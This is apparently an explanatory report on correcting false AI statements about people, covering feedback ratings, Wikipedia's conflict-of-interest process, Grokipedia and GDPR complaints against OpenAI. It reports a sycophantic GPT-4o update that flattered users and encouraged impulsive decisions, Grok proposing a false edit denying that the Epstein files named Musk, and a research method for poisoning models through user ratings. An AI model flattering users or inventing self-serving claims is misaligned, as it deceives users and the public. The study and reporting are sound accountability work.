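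A rating normally doesn't show whether the rater is the subject of the claim, either. If Marchetti gives the claim about the fine a thumbs-down, her rating looks the same as one from a customer who wanted a shorter answer or a restaurant owner trying to hide a real fine.

Other users' ratings may even reinforce the error. Suppose 500 people read that the city fined the Blue Heron, and ten of them rate the answer. Nine don't know that it is false and give it a thumbs-up for being clear and specific. The tenth, Marchetti, knows it is false and objects. Training on these ratings would make the chatbot more likely to repeat the claim.

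OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", but gives no figure for how often the problem is a factual error. A thumbs-up is probably weaker evidence of accuracy, because most readers can't check what they read. In April 2025, the company found that user approval could be misleading.

### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that was too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

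The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Because OpenAI made the changes together, its account doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

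OpenAI's checks before release had mostly looked good. Users who tried the new version in the A/B test liked it. Some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the version based on the users' reactions. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good.

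People asking about themselves or their businesses may show the same preference and rate flattering answers more highly, so their ratings could add to the bias from one-sided reporting.

OpenAI took about two days to recognise the problem, even though the update affected a huge number of conversations. A false claim about one restaurant would be much harder to spot in the overall figures.

### Using ratings to teach a model something false

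If ratings can change what a model says about a subject, people might use them to insert false claims. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues tested this in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, later revised) on two 7-billion-parameter models, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5. In the attack, an ordinary user leads the model to produce a false statement and then rates it highly. The researchers mixed these ratings with harmless ones, trained the model on the mixture, and then asked it about the subject.

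The main experiments used 2,000 training examples, 10% of which were poisoned to reward the false statement. The training method makes highly rated answers more likely, and poorly rated ones less likely, than in a saved copy of the original model.

Hillel and colleagues first tested an attacker who could write examples directly into the training data. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open ones. Its score on a short general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%. Ordinary users don't have this access, so these figures are an upper limit.

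The results were much weaker for an ordinary user. On questions about invented creatures and other made-up subjects, the share of false multiple-choice answers rose from 5% to 51% with one version of the attack and 65% with another. Each question had two options, so random answers would be false 50% of the time. The 51% may therefore mean that the attack made the model's answers close to random rather than teaching it the false claim.

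The attack mostly failed on open questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot. The model went back to its original answers with every mixture of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of them were poisoned. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. The attack was more successful at making a model write insecure code, which the model did in 60% of open tasks. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to strengthen something a model already does than to make it accept a new fact.

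They tried a second training method, DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They describe the effects as comparable, but the false claim appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. The choice of training method may matter a great deal.

The experiments don't show that someone could do this to ChatGPT. Hillel and colleagues simulated the ratings instead of sending them through a company's website, and commercial developers may filter suspicious ratings before using them. OpenAI also combines thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with other reward signals, some of which reward correct answers. The researchers tested whether GPT-5 would produce the false statements, but they didn't train it on the ratings.

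### Which defences have been tested

Dishonest ratings can change a model even when honest ones far outnumber them. Hillel and colleagues tested this with false financial news. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% without any poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the total, probably because ordinary ratings are about other things and don't contradict the false claim. This test was also multiple choice, so the effect on open questions could be much smaller.

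General ability tests wouldn't have caught the attack either, since the scores hardly changed. Hillel and colleagues call for developers to audit and filter ratings, but their experiments don't test either measure. A developer could also limit how much one account's ratings count, though an attacker might open more accounts.

It would probably be safer to use ratings only to flag answers for checking. If several people gave answers about the Blue Heron a thumbs-down, the developer could send the answers to an adjudicator and ask Marchetti for evidence. Once the adjudicator had confirmed the correction, the developer could write the training examples itself. The 93% result suggests that this can change a small model's open answers, but teaching the model about two invented subjects took 200 examples. At 100 examples per fact, 1,000 corrections would need 100,000 examples, and if the adjudicator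 got one wrong, the developer would train the model on the same mistake 100 times.

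## Wikipedia: how an encyclopedia handles corrections from its subjects

Wikipedia's volunteers were judging corrections from interested parties long before chatbots existed. Almost anyone can edit the site, so a subject who spots a mistake about herself could quickly fix it. Wikipedia asks most subjects to put their case to a volunteer instead. The volunteer acts as the adjudicator, guided by written rules on how much weight to give a subject's word.

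### Asking instead of editing

Wikipedia's conflict of interest (COI) guideline covers people who write about themselves or their family, friends, clients or employer. Under the guideline, a COI describes someone's position, not their honesty. For example, a judge married to one of the parties shouldn't hear the case, even though she might rule fairly.

Under the April 2024 guideline, people with a conflict of interest were strongly discouraged from editing the affected article directly and were expected to disclose the connection. The rule for paid editors is stricter. Since June 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, has required them in its terms of use to name their employer and client and to declare any other relevant connection.

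Suppose Wikipedia had an article on the Blue Heron that named Daniel Price as the owner. Rosa Marchetti would open the article's talk page, a public page where editors discuss changes, and ask them to replace his name with hers. She would disclose that she owns the restaurant and link to a source. She would also include a template, a short piece of code that puts her request in a queue. A volunteer would then make the change or decline it, usually with an explanation.

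The guideline tells volunteers to distrust these requests. They should search for independent sources themselves instead of relying on the ones a paid editor supplies, and check whether the new text omits anything important or hides something negative among unnecessary details. A volunteer who follows this advice might confirm that the Blue Heron won an award and also find that the city had fined it.

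Competitors and opponents can have a conflict of interest too. A rival restaurateur could point out that the award was false, but like Marchetti, he should do it on the talk page. Wikipedia gets some of the benefit of rivals checking each other without letting either write the article.

Ordinary readers rarely see how Wikipedia handles these corrections. In 2012 a Munich court ruled that a company that edits Wikipedia to influence customers is engaging in covert advertising. Disclosure on a talk page wasn't enough, because the court thought readers couldn't be expected to look there.

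### Faster rules for living people

An article that falsely accuses someone of a crime can harm them while they wait for a volunteer to respond. Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons therefore says that editors must remove unsourced or poorly sourced contentious claims about a living person immediately, without discussing them first.

Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest (COI) guideline lets the subject of an article edit it herself to remove defamation or to fix a serious error that needs quick correction. She is then asked to email Wikipedia's volunteer response team, or to post on the article's talk page or the biographies of living persons noticeboard. In December 2025 that noticeboard still carried a note that edits by the subject may be welcome in some cases.

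Emails to the response team are private, so a woman whose article wrongly describes her as seriously ill can report the error without discussing her health on a public page. Volunteers can remove a claim after such an email, but they normally can't add one based on it, because readers couldn't check the source.

The removal rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the claim. If the article gave no source for the fine, Marchetti wouldn't have to prove that the city never fined her to get the claim removed. The rule also covers praise, so in principle editors would remove an undeserved award as quickly as a false accusation. But someone other than the supposed winner would probably have to notice the award first.

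A false claim with a respectable source is harder to remove. If a local newspaper had wrongly reported the fine, a volunteer would find the story and probably keep the claim. Marchetti would first have to persuade the newspaper to correct the story, and newspapers in Maier's survey rarely corrected their errors.

### Why the subject's word is not enough

Two of Wikipedia's main rules prevent volunteers from accepting a correction on Marchetti's word alone. As Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2025) explain in *Epistemic Substitution*, one requires information to be attributable to reliable, published sources, and the other bans unpublished research and analysis. Volunteers, who are mostly anonymous, have no special knowledge of most topics, so they can check whether a source supports a sentence much more easily than whether the sentence is true. They also can't easily tell whether a message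 really comes from Marchetti.

The best-known clash over this rule involved the novelist Philip Roth. His novel *The Human Stain* (2000) is about Coleman Silk, a light-skinned Black professor who passes as white. Several reviewers thought Roth had based Silk on Anatole Broyard, a New York literary editor whose Black ancestry became widely known only after his death. In 2012 Roth tried to get this theory removed from the novel's Wikipedia article. A Wikipedia administrator accepted that an author is the greatest authority on his own work but told him Wikipedia required secondary sources.

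That September, Roth published an open letter to Wikipedia on The New Yorker's website. He wrote that Broyard had nothing to do with the book and that his inspiration was his friend Melvin Tumin, a Princeton sociologist who had faced an inquiry over supposedly racist language about two Black students. Editors then added his account to the article, which now reports both the reviewers' theory and his denial.

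The refusal looks absurd, since nobody knew better than Roth where he got the idea. His published letter contained no evidence beyond his word, which he had already given, but it was a permanent statement under his own name, in a magazine whose editors knew who he was, and anyone who disagreed could answer it.

Roth was also objecting to a partly true claim. Reviewers had suggested Broyard as the inspiration, and Roth's knowledge of his own intentions couldn't change that. The best correction was to add his account and keep theirs, because an adjudicator who removed the passage on his word would have made the article less informative.

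The dispute might have ended without the letter, because a published source for part of Roth's account already existed. He had told Bloomberg in 2008 that he started the book before he learned about Broyard's ancestry. Subjects may have evidence that would persuade an adjudicator without knowing that it would.

Few people can get a letter into The New Yorker, but Wikipedia does let editors cite a person's own website for simple facts about that person, such as a date of birth, provided that the claim isn't unduly self-serving. This helps with many minor errors. It wouldn't help Marchetti show that she was never fined, because a restaurant's denial on its own website would be too self-serving to cite.

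### A request reviewed sentence by sentence

Someone connected with the Medical Journal of Australia once asked Wikipedia to expand its article on the journal and supplied a large block of new text. Thomas Shafee, the volunteer who handled the request, compared the text by hand with the existing article so that he could accept or reject each sentence separately. He described the process in a comment on an article that William Beutler, a public relations consultant, wrote for The Signpost, a newspaper about Wikipedia written by its volunteers.

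Shafee wanted software that would do this for every large request. If a volunteer rejected a sentence because it had no reference, the requester could supply one without starting again. AI developers could do the same. If a complaint about a chatbot's biography contained four good corrections and one attempt to hide a bankruptcy, the developer could judge each one separately.

Reviewing a request takes a lot of time. The *Guide to effective COI edit requests*, an essay by Wikipedia volunteers, warns that an edit twice as large can take four times as long to review. It advises people to give the exact words they want to add or remove, explain why, and separate uncontroversial changes from doubtful ones. Volunteers are free to ignore a request, and the essay warns that they may all ignore a badly prepared one.

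### How well does the queue work?

In May 2024, 149 requests were waiting, but that number alone doesn't show how long people waited. Volunteers would clear them in about two weeks if they decided ten a day, or two and a half months if they decided two a day. An average wait would also hide large differences between requests, since a volunteer can correct a misspelt name in a minute but may put off a rewritten company history for weeks.

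There are no good figures for the share of requests that volunteers accept, or for how often they decide correctly. According to a Wikipedia project page, nobody had measured the problem as of 2017. The volunteers who run WikiProject Edit requests, a group trying to reform the process, acknowledge that reviewers are inconsistent about when to decline a request. Wikipedia is therefore more useful as a source of ideas about rules than of evidence about precision.

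Most of the detailed criticism comes from people who make requests for a living. Beutler complained in *Why the Terms of Use change didn't curtail undisclosed paid editing* (2019) that a request waits for an unknown time and that a volunteer then judges it by unspecified criteria. He counted about a dozen Wikipedia pages that a newcomer might take as the place to start. He proposed a form with separate boxes for the problem, the solution and the journalistic sources. He thought people who felt they had been heard fairly would be less likely to edit in secret after a refusal.

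Beutler sells help with this process, so he benefits if Wikipedia accepts more requests, though he might lose some business if the process became simple enough for his clients to manage alone. He acknowledged that a small group of volunteers had largely kept up with the queue. His firm, Beutler Ink, reported in *BINK Quarterly* (2026) that volunteers had since adopted several of its proposals, including a summary of each request.

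Widefox, one of the volunteers who replied to his article, argued that even perfect paid requests would distort the encyclopedia, because each one takes a volunteer away from an article whose subject can't afford a consultant. An AI developer with a limited number of reviewers could have the same problem. Companies with public relations staff would send well-prepared complaints, and Marchetti's might be reviewed last. Beutler suggested, against his own interest, that people with a conflict of interest might pay for a fair and timely hearing. A developer could fund more reviewers by charging companies, but if it also charged private people, many errors would go unreported.

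### What public relations staff report

Marcia DiStaso, who then taught public relations at Pennsylvania State University, surveyed 1,284 people in the field in 2012. Among those familiar with the Wikipedia article about their company or client, 60% said it contained factual errors. Those who had asked for changes on a talk page typically waited days for a reply, and 24% never got one.

The 60% is close to the share of newspaper stories in which sources find errors, and it has the same weakness, since nobody checked the complaints. Wikipedia volunteers also objected that the figure counted respondents, not articles, so it couldn't support headlines claiming that most company articles were wrong. They pointed out that it left out people who had no article or didn't know whether theirs contained errors, and that people with a grievance against Wikipedia may have been more willing to fill in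 the survey.

Public relations staff are not quite subjects, either. They may know the company's revenue and the name of its chief executive, but only the official explanation of why the previous one left. Their job is to improve the company's image, so their reports are probably more one-sided than an ordinary employee's.

The 24% figure may be the more useful result, because people can remember whether they got a reply even if they are biased about what the article should contain. But it is old and predates the queue's current form.

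### Subjects who edit in secret

Some subjects pay to have their articles changed instead of requesting corrections. Wiki-PR, an American company, wrote and edited articles for paying clients through accounts that appeared to belong to unconnected volunteers. A volunteer became suspicious of a few of these accounts in 2012, and an investigation linked them to many others with similar habits. By October 2013 Wikipedia had blocked about 250 accounts. The Wikimedia Foundation changed its terms of use the next year, but Beutler writes that Wiki-PR renamed itself Status Labs and carried on.

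In 2015 volunteers found a second network, which they called Orangemoody after one of its accounts. They connected 381 accounts through technical data and similarities in behavior, blocked them all, and deleted 210 articles.

Orangemoody's operators looked for people and small businesses whose draft articles Wikipedia had rejected. They posed as experienced editors and offered to get the articles published for a fee. Some later demanded a monthly payment to protect the article from deletion. The offer was believable because the victims already wanted an article and didn't understand how Wikipedia made decisions. Subjects of AI claims could be vulnerable to the same fraud, particularly if developers never explain who decides on a complaint.

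In both cases, investigators found the networks because many accounts behaved alike. A company that used one account to delete one paragraph would have left them much less evidence. The 631 accounts are therefore a minimum, and Beutler notes that there is no reliable estimate of how much undisclosed paid editing happens. The strict rules for honest subjects may even encourage it, since someone who discloses a COI faces extra scrutiny and has to wait in a queue, while someone who hides it can change the article at once.

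### Grokipedia: an AI as the adjudicator

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia in October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk considers politically biased. xAI's chatbot, Grok, writes the articles, except for those copied from Wikipedia. Readers can't edit the articles, but they can suggest changes through a form. Grok decides whether to make each change and gives its reasons. Grokipedia is thus a large public trial of letting an AI decide on corrections to AI-written text.

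Grokipedia can act on corrections quickly. The Cornell Review's *Musk Launches Grokipedia, an AI-written Encyclopedia* reports at least ten errors in one article, including a claim that a university had more than 1,000 club teams. The Review submitted two corrections and one suggestion, and Grok updated the page within seven minutes.

At first people suggested changes to very few of Grokipedia's pages. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,116 suggestions that 4,506 people had made by 24 November 2025. They concerned 4,730 pages, or about half a percent of the encyclopedia. The pages with the largest shares of contributors were about Musk, his companies, Hitler, Putin, climate change and similar topics. Hardly anyone was checking the biographies of obscure people, where help from the subjects would be most useful.

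One-sided reporting may affect Grokipedia too. Hadad and colleagues found that its introductions to some politicians, including Donald Trump and Marco Rubio, were more admiring than Wikipedia's and gave less space to controversy. The study didn't assess whether the introductions were accurate, but their subjects have little reason to check. The Russian philosopher Aleksandr Dugin has publicly praised his Grokipedia article as better than the one on Wikipedia.

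### One blog post, two decisions

The fullest account of a correction comes from Charlie Savage, a reporter at The New York Times. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026), he reports that the basic facts in his Grokipedia entry were correct and more detailed than Wikipedia's, but that the section on controversies was largely fiction. According to the entry, he wrote an article about Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer, on 30 July 2020, and a National Review writer then published an article accusing him of quoting selectively from Clinesmith's plea agreement. Neither article existed. Savage had in fact criticised the National Review writer, who admitted a mistake.

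Some of his other complaints are harder to judge. The entry cited a law professor's review of his book *Power Wars* as evidence of bias in favour of the Obama administration. Savage objects that the reviewer wanted more about military lawyers and explicitly cleared him of bias against them. But the same review called the book "essentially a polemic", so another reader might think the entry exaggerated real criticism rather than inventing it. Savage was also pleased that the entry left out a true story from his teenage years that people like to bring up. If he had been the only checker, nobody would have reported the omission.

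In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), Savage describes how an experienced Wikipedia editor who uses the pseudonym Virginia Belmont offered to test whether Grok would accept his corrections. She first gave Grok a link to his blog post and asked it to confirm what he had written and correct the article. Grok refused, calling the request too vague and objecting that the article's subject had published the post himself, might want to counter criticism and had no independent support.

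These are sensible reasons, and a Wikipedia volunteer might have given them too. But Savage couldn't find an independent source for his side, because publications don't usually cover events that never happened. Under Wikipedia's rule for living people, he wouldn't have needed one. The National Review article didn't exist, so the accusation had no source and any editor could have deleted the claim.

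Savage then noticed that Clinesmith's plea agreement was dated 19 August, almost three weeks after the article that had supposedly quoted it. Belmont made a second request about this accusation alone and added a Justice Department press release that gave the date. Grok agreed to delete the passage, this time calling the blog post reliable because it came "from the subject of the article".

Grok first treated the post's origin as a weakness and then as a strength. The second request was narrower and had independent evidence. Belmont didn't test the two changes separately, so either could have made the difference. The decision was right, because an adjudicator should believe a subject more when a government document supports part of his story. But the explanation would worry anyone who wants consistent rules, since an article's subject is no more reliable in one request than in the next.

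Savage then submitted corrections himself and eventually got Grok to fix or delete most of the false claims. He had hesitated because Wikipedia discourages people from editing pages about themselves, but he decided this was acceptable because an adjudicator of sorts was checking his requests. He had written about Clinesmith for years, knew where to find court records and had an expert helper. Marchetti would probably have given up after the first refusal.

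Other users have found that wording matters. *Grokipedia update editing mess*, a repost on the site techyes of an article by The Verge's Robert Hart, describes two similar requests about Musk's entry, both asking Grok to check a claim about low birth rates and the fall of Rome. Grok rejected one as unnecessary and accepted the other, which used different wording. If phrasing can change the decision, people who are able to try twenty versions of a request have an advantage over people who try once.

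Grok may also rely more than Wikipedia's volunteers do on what people publish about themselves. Mehdizadeh and colleagues compared the citations in 1,000 pairs of articles on the same topics and found that Grokipedia relies proportionally more on user-generated content, such as personal blogs and social media posts, and less on academic work and journalism. This could help honest subjects who have no press coverage, as well as dishonest ones who write a blog post before filling in the form.

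### How many suggestions Grok accepts

The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University analysed Grokipedia's public record of edits. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that Grok accepted 70% of people's suggestions and about two-thirds of its own. By then, more than three-quarters of the suggestions came from Grok. A later analysis of 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 pages, *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026), reports that Grokipedia had approved 76.5% of factual edits before April 2026. Grok had made more than half of all the requests in that data, so the figure isn't an approval rate for human suggestions.

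Neither analysis measured how often the decisions were correct. If about 71% of the suggestions were valid, an adjudicator that accepted 90% of the valid ones and 20% of the bad ones would accept 70% overall. So would an adjudicator that ignored the evidence and accepted 70% at random. To tell them apart, researchers would have to take a random sample of decided suggestions and check the facts themselves.

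The figures also don't show how subjects fare, because the record doesn't mark who is writing about themselves. DiResta and Robertson found that 13 people had made 43% of the human suggestions on Grokipedia. Someone who has submitted thousands of edits has learned what Grok accepts, unlike a subject with one complaint.

Grok's suggestions are a reason to be cautious about letting it check itself. On 30 January 2026, the US government released a batch of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that mentioned Musk several times. The next day, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him.

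### When the reviews stopped

In the first months, Grok typically decided on a suggestion in about three minutes, but it stopped making decisions around 24 April 2026. DiResta and Robertson noticed that suggestions had been waiting for weeks and tested the system by submitting an undisputed fact, that SpaceX had sold shares to the public in June. Grok did not act on it. The queue had reached 13,002 suggestions by August, and xAI had made no announcement. Wikipedia's queue of 149 was much shorter, and volunteers could discuss it in public.

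The record of past decisions had become unreliable too. In March xAI's system appears to have rewritten articles across the encyclopedia, which broke the links between old suggestions and the passages they concerned. The log then relabelled many accepted edits as rejected, so subjects whose corrections had been accepted could no longer use it to prove that. For example, Grok had approved ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales, and nine of them now appeared as rejected even though the article seemed to include the changes.

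Errors in Grokipedia also reach people who never visit it. DiResta and Robertson cite an analysis from March 2026 that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. While the reviews were suspended, someone with a false Grokipedia biography couldn't get it corrected, and other companies' chatbots could keep repeating it.

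Grokipedia resumed updating its articles and acting on suggestions in September 2026. Two months later, the journalist Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, reported that it had two entries on him. One merged his career with that of a baseball coach with the same name.

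## Data protection cases: the right to have false AI statements corrected

Wikipedia and Grokipedia accept corrections voluntarily. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, also gives people a legal right to have false information about them corrected. Since 2023, several people have tried to use this right against ChatGPT.

### What a subject can demand

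The GDPR places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Suppose the Blue Heron were in Milan and ChatGPT named Daniel Price as its owner. Rosa Marchetti would treat OpenAI as the controller and could rely on four rules:

- Accuracy, Article 5(1)(d): OpenAI must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay, even if nobody complains.
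- Access, Article 15: she can ask what data OpenAI has about her, where it got them and who has received them.
- *Rectification*, Article 16: she can have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed.
- Restriction, Article 18: while OpenAI checks a fact she disputes, she can insist that it store the data without otherwise using them.

OpenAI would have one month to act on her request or explain its refusal. It could take two more months if the request was complicated, but it would have to tell her about the delay within the first month. If it refused, she could go to court or complain to her country's data protection authority, the public body that enforces the GDPR.

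For a chatbot, restriction would mean suppressing a claim as soon as its subject disputes it. That would help Marchetti against a false claim of a fine, but it would also let another owner hide a real fine until the check was finished. However, the GDPR allows a controller to keep using disputed data to protect other people's rights or for an important public interest, and a developer might be able to justify showing an accurate hygiene record on those grounds.

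The GDPR protects people, not companies. If Marchetti runs the restaurant in her own name, a claim that the city fined it is about her. If a company owns it, the claim is mostly about the company, and the GDPR may not help her. The claim that Daniel Price is the owner is about a person either way, so if he exists, he could ask for a correction too.

Only the person concerned can demand rectification. If ChatGPT wrongly said that Marchetti had trained in Lyon, a rival restaurateur couldn't require OpenAI to correct it. The rival could alert the data protection authority, which can investigate on its own initiative but would probably give the complaint low priority. The right to rectification does nothing about one-sided reporting, because it relies on the person who benefits from a flattering error to report it.

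### Does the model contain personal data?

Lawyers disagree about what a developer would have to correct. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a language model contains no personal data. The model breaks names into fragments and stores numerical relationships between the fragments, so it has no record of Marchetti that anyone could look up. On this view, she can demand access to the chatbot's answers about her and have them corrected, but she has no such rights over the model.

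The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a stricter view of models in its Opinion 28/2024 that December. It advised authorities to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous. A model trained on personal data qualifies only if people are very unlikely to obtain those data from it, whether by a deliberate attack or through ordinary questions. Many models would presumably fail this test, since researchers have repeatedly extracted personal details from them.

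The Board's test concerns real information from the training data, so it is hard to apply to invented claims. If ChatGPT made up Daniel Price's ownership, the training data contained no such fact to extract. But a false statement about an identifiable person is still personal data once the chatbot produces it, so the GDPR covers the answer on either view.

The disagreement affects which repair the law would require. If only the answers count, an output filter that reliably blocked the false claim might be enough. If the model itself holds the data, a filter leaves them in place, and an authority could order OpenAI to change the model, which is hard to do for one fact without damaging others. The rules may also change, because a European Commission proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would rewrite the definition of personal data. The Vienna-based organisation noyb, which brings privacy cases and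 has taken two complaints about false ChatGPT answers to regulators, criticises the proposal in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

### How much proof a subject must supply

The EU's Court of Justice has ruled twice on what a person must prove to get inaccurate data removed or corrected. Neither case involved a chatbot, but the rulings are the best available guide to what a developer could ask Marchetti to prove.

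*TU and RE v Google* (C-460/20, decided in 2022) concerned a man who ran financial services companies, and his partner. A website had published articles that criticised the companies' investment model and included photographs of the couple with a luxury car, a helicopter and a plane. Other publications had accused the website's operator of using such articles for blackmail. The couple asked Google to stop showing the articles in searches for their names, arguing that they contained false claims. Google refused, saying it couldn't tell whether the claims were accurate.

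The Court required the person who wants the removal to prove that the information, or at least a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate. They need only supply evidence that they could reasonably be expected to find, and they don't have to win a case against the website first. If this evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious, the search engine must remove the result. Otherwise it can leave the result up without investigating further. When it learns that a court or authority is examining the dispute, it must add a warning to the result.

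*Deldits* (C-247/23, decided in 2025) concerned a transgender man from Iran who had received refugee status in Hungary, where the asylum register listed him as female. He supplied medical certificates and asked the authority to correct the entry, but it refused because he hadn't proved that he had undergone surgery. The Court ruled that the authority could ask for relevant and sufficient evidence but couldn't insist on surgery. The Court also ruled that an entry's accuracy depends on the purpose for which the authority collected the data, which here was to identify the refugee.

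If the same rules apply to chatbots, Marchetti could prove her ownership with an extract from the business register, and OpenAI couldn't require her to get a court judgment. The false claim that she was fined would be harder to disprove, and a copy of her inspection record might be the most she could reasonably be expected to provide. She could also argue that a chatbot developer should do more checking than a search engine, which only links to pages other people wrote.

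Subjects can only use their evidence if they have a way to submit it. Adnkronos' *Diritto all'oblio* (2026) reports that a Milan court ordered Google to let people send documents with their requests to remove search results, and to explain refusals in terms they can understand. The court gave Google, which had by then been handling such requests for 12 years, until 15 November 2026 to comply.

### Łukasz Olejnik and the wrong paper

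Łukasz Olejnik, an independent researcher in security and privacy, asked ChatGPT for his biography in 2023. It gave the wrong title and date for one of his papers and credited him with several articles he hadn't written. These errors were among the easiest for a subject to report, since anyone can look up who wrote a paper.

On 27 March Olejnik asked OpenAI to correct the paper's details and send him the data it had about him. His lawyer's *Complaint Against Unlawful Processing of Personal Data* (Gawronski, 2023) describes the replies. OpenAI first considered the matter settled because it had blocked ChatGPT from answering questions that contained his name. On 18 April it wrote that it couldn't change the statement but could stop ChatGPT from producing his name if he wanted. OpenAI replied within the one-month deadline but didn't correct anything.

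That August, Olejnik complained to UODO, Poland's data protection authority. He wanted it to make OpenAI give him his data, correct the errors and hand over its assessment of ChatGPT's privacy risks. In May 2025, the authority's president expected to decide within weeks (Newman, 2025, *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks*). The authority doesn't appear to have published a decision since.

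### A birthday that OpenAI couldn't correct

In April 2024 noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure. Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reports that he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for his date of birth and got wrong answers. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, or block it without also blocking other information about him. noyb wanted the authority to investigate, order OpenAI to comply and impose a fine.

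The case has mostly been about who should handle it. According to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian authority first tried to arrange a settlement. In June 2024 OpenAI replied to the man's request for his data, but noyb thought the reply was still incomplete. In September the authority concluded that Austria could not decide the case alone. By January 2025 the case had reached the complaints unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission, and it was still pending at the end of 2025.

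It moved because of a GDPR rule called the one-stop shop. A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main European office, and OpenAI's is in Dublin. This spares companies from facing some thirty regulators, but it leaves one authority to decide most complaints about the largest technology firms.

### Arve Hjalmar Holmen and the invented murders

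Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. In its complaint, noyb (2025) pointed out that ChatGPT got his home town and the number and sex of his children right, and the age gap between two of them nearly right. These details would have made the story more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly.

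Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply that didn't address his case. In March 2025 noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and adjust the model so that it gave accurate answers about him. It also asked the authority to restrict the use of his data during the investigation and to fine OpenAI. Norway isn't in the EU but applies the GDPR.

noyb tried to keep this complaint out of Ireland. It filed against OpenAI's American company alone, arguing that the Dublin office employed mainly sales staff and had no real say over the model. It also accused the Irish authority of protecting companies through "inaction". The attempt failed. By June 2025 the Irish authority was in charge, and noyb still listed the case as pending in early 2026.

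By the time noyb complained, OpenAI had added web searches to ChatGPT, and noyb acknowledged that the new version was less likely to repeat the story. Developers replace models faster than regulators decide cases, so an authority may rule on a model that nobody uses any more. A ruling could still help the next person, because OpenAI would learn what it has to do when someone reports a false answer. Holmen could also have sued for defamation, which has its own rules.

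### Italy's annulled fine

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted much faster than the others. It temporarily banned OpenAI from using Italians' data ten days after a technical fault in ChatGPT on 20 March 2023. Press reports of the fault, rather than a false statement, had prompted the Garante to open its case, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024).

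In April 2023 the Garante set conditions for lifting the ban, including that OpenAI let people have inaccurate data corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI introduced a way to request erasure and told the Garante that it couldn't yet correct errors. The erasure option may be the most useful thing European regulators have so far obtained for the subjects of false answers. The Garante got it within weeks by threatening to keep the service closed.

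In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without first establishing a legal basis, told people too little about how it used their data, and failed to check users' ages, report the March 2023 fault to the Garante or run an information campaign that the Garante had ordered. Inaccurate answers weren't among the violations, so even if the fine had stood, it wouldn't have been evidence that authorities punish false statements.

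Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision that March because the wrong country's authority had made it. The Irish authority had confirmed on 15 February 2024 that OpenAI had its European base in Ireland. The Garante had opened its formal proceedings three weeks earlier but didn't decide until November. It argued that it could still punish violations that were over by February, and noted that it had sent the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge instead relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board and ruled that a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already made its final decision. She added that the Garante's approach would force a court to examine the violations before settling which authority could punish them.

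She therefore didn't consider OpenAI's nine other objections. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations. A commentator at the Cross-Border Data Forum had thought the fine too high but found the underlying violations hard to dispute. No appeal by the Garante appears to be public.

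The ruling doesn't bind other countries, but it could affect Olejnik. If the Polish authority followed the Rome court's reasoning, it would have to send his complaint to Dublin, more than three years after he asked OpenAI to correct the title of a paper.

### What Canadian regulators found about accuracy

*Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) is the most detailed official account of how OpenAI handles corrections. It presents the findings of a three-year investigation by Canada's federal privacy regulator and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The regulators interviewed OpenAI's employees, reviewed its internal evaluations and tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

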